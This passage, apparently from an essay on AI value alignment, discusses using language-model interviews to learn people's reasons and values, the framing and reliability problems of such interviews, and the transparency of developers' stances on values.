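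One method they discuss, developed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks people to reflect on what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. If it asked which advice they preferred, they might divide into two camps, and if it asked for principles, they might reply with slogans.

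Knowing people's reasons could reduce several of the ambiguities above. If the woman in the earlier example says she picks soup because it is quick to eat, a system has some evidence about her goal and what else she might like. Knowing that she cares about kindness in an answer may help the system judge answers that no rater has seen.

But an interview is also a frame. The interviewer must choose which dilemmas to present, and Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a theory of what values are. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgments about their own values can depend on the order of the questions. The reasons people give are not always reliable either, since most raters in Wu's experiment readily defended answers they had rejected.

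People's standards can also conflict. Participants in Grubiak and colleagues' study, for example, endorsed both sticking to long-term plans and enjoying unhealthy treats. A system that had learned both standards still couldn't determine whether the man on the sofa should go running.

Edelman and colleagues accept that their approach is still mostly theoretical and that it takes a stance on what counts as a value. But people can at least dispute a stance that is stated openly. If a developer explains why comparisons should count for more than scores, users can challenge the explanation. That is much harder if the developer has simply left the scores out of the training data.
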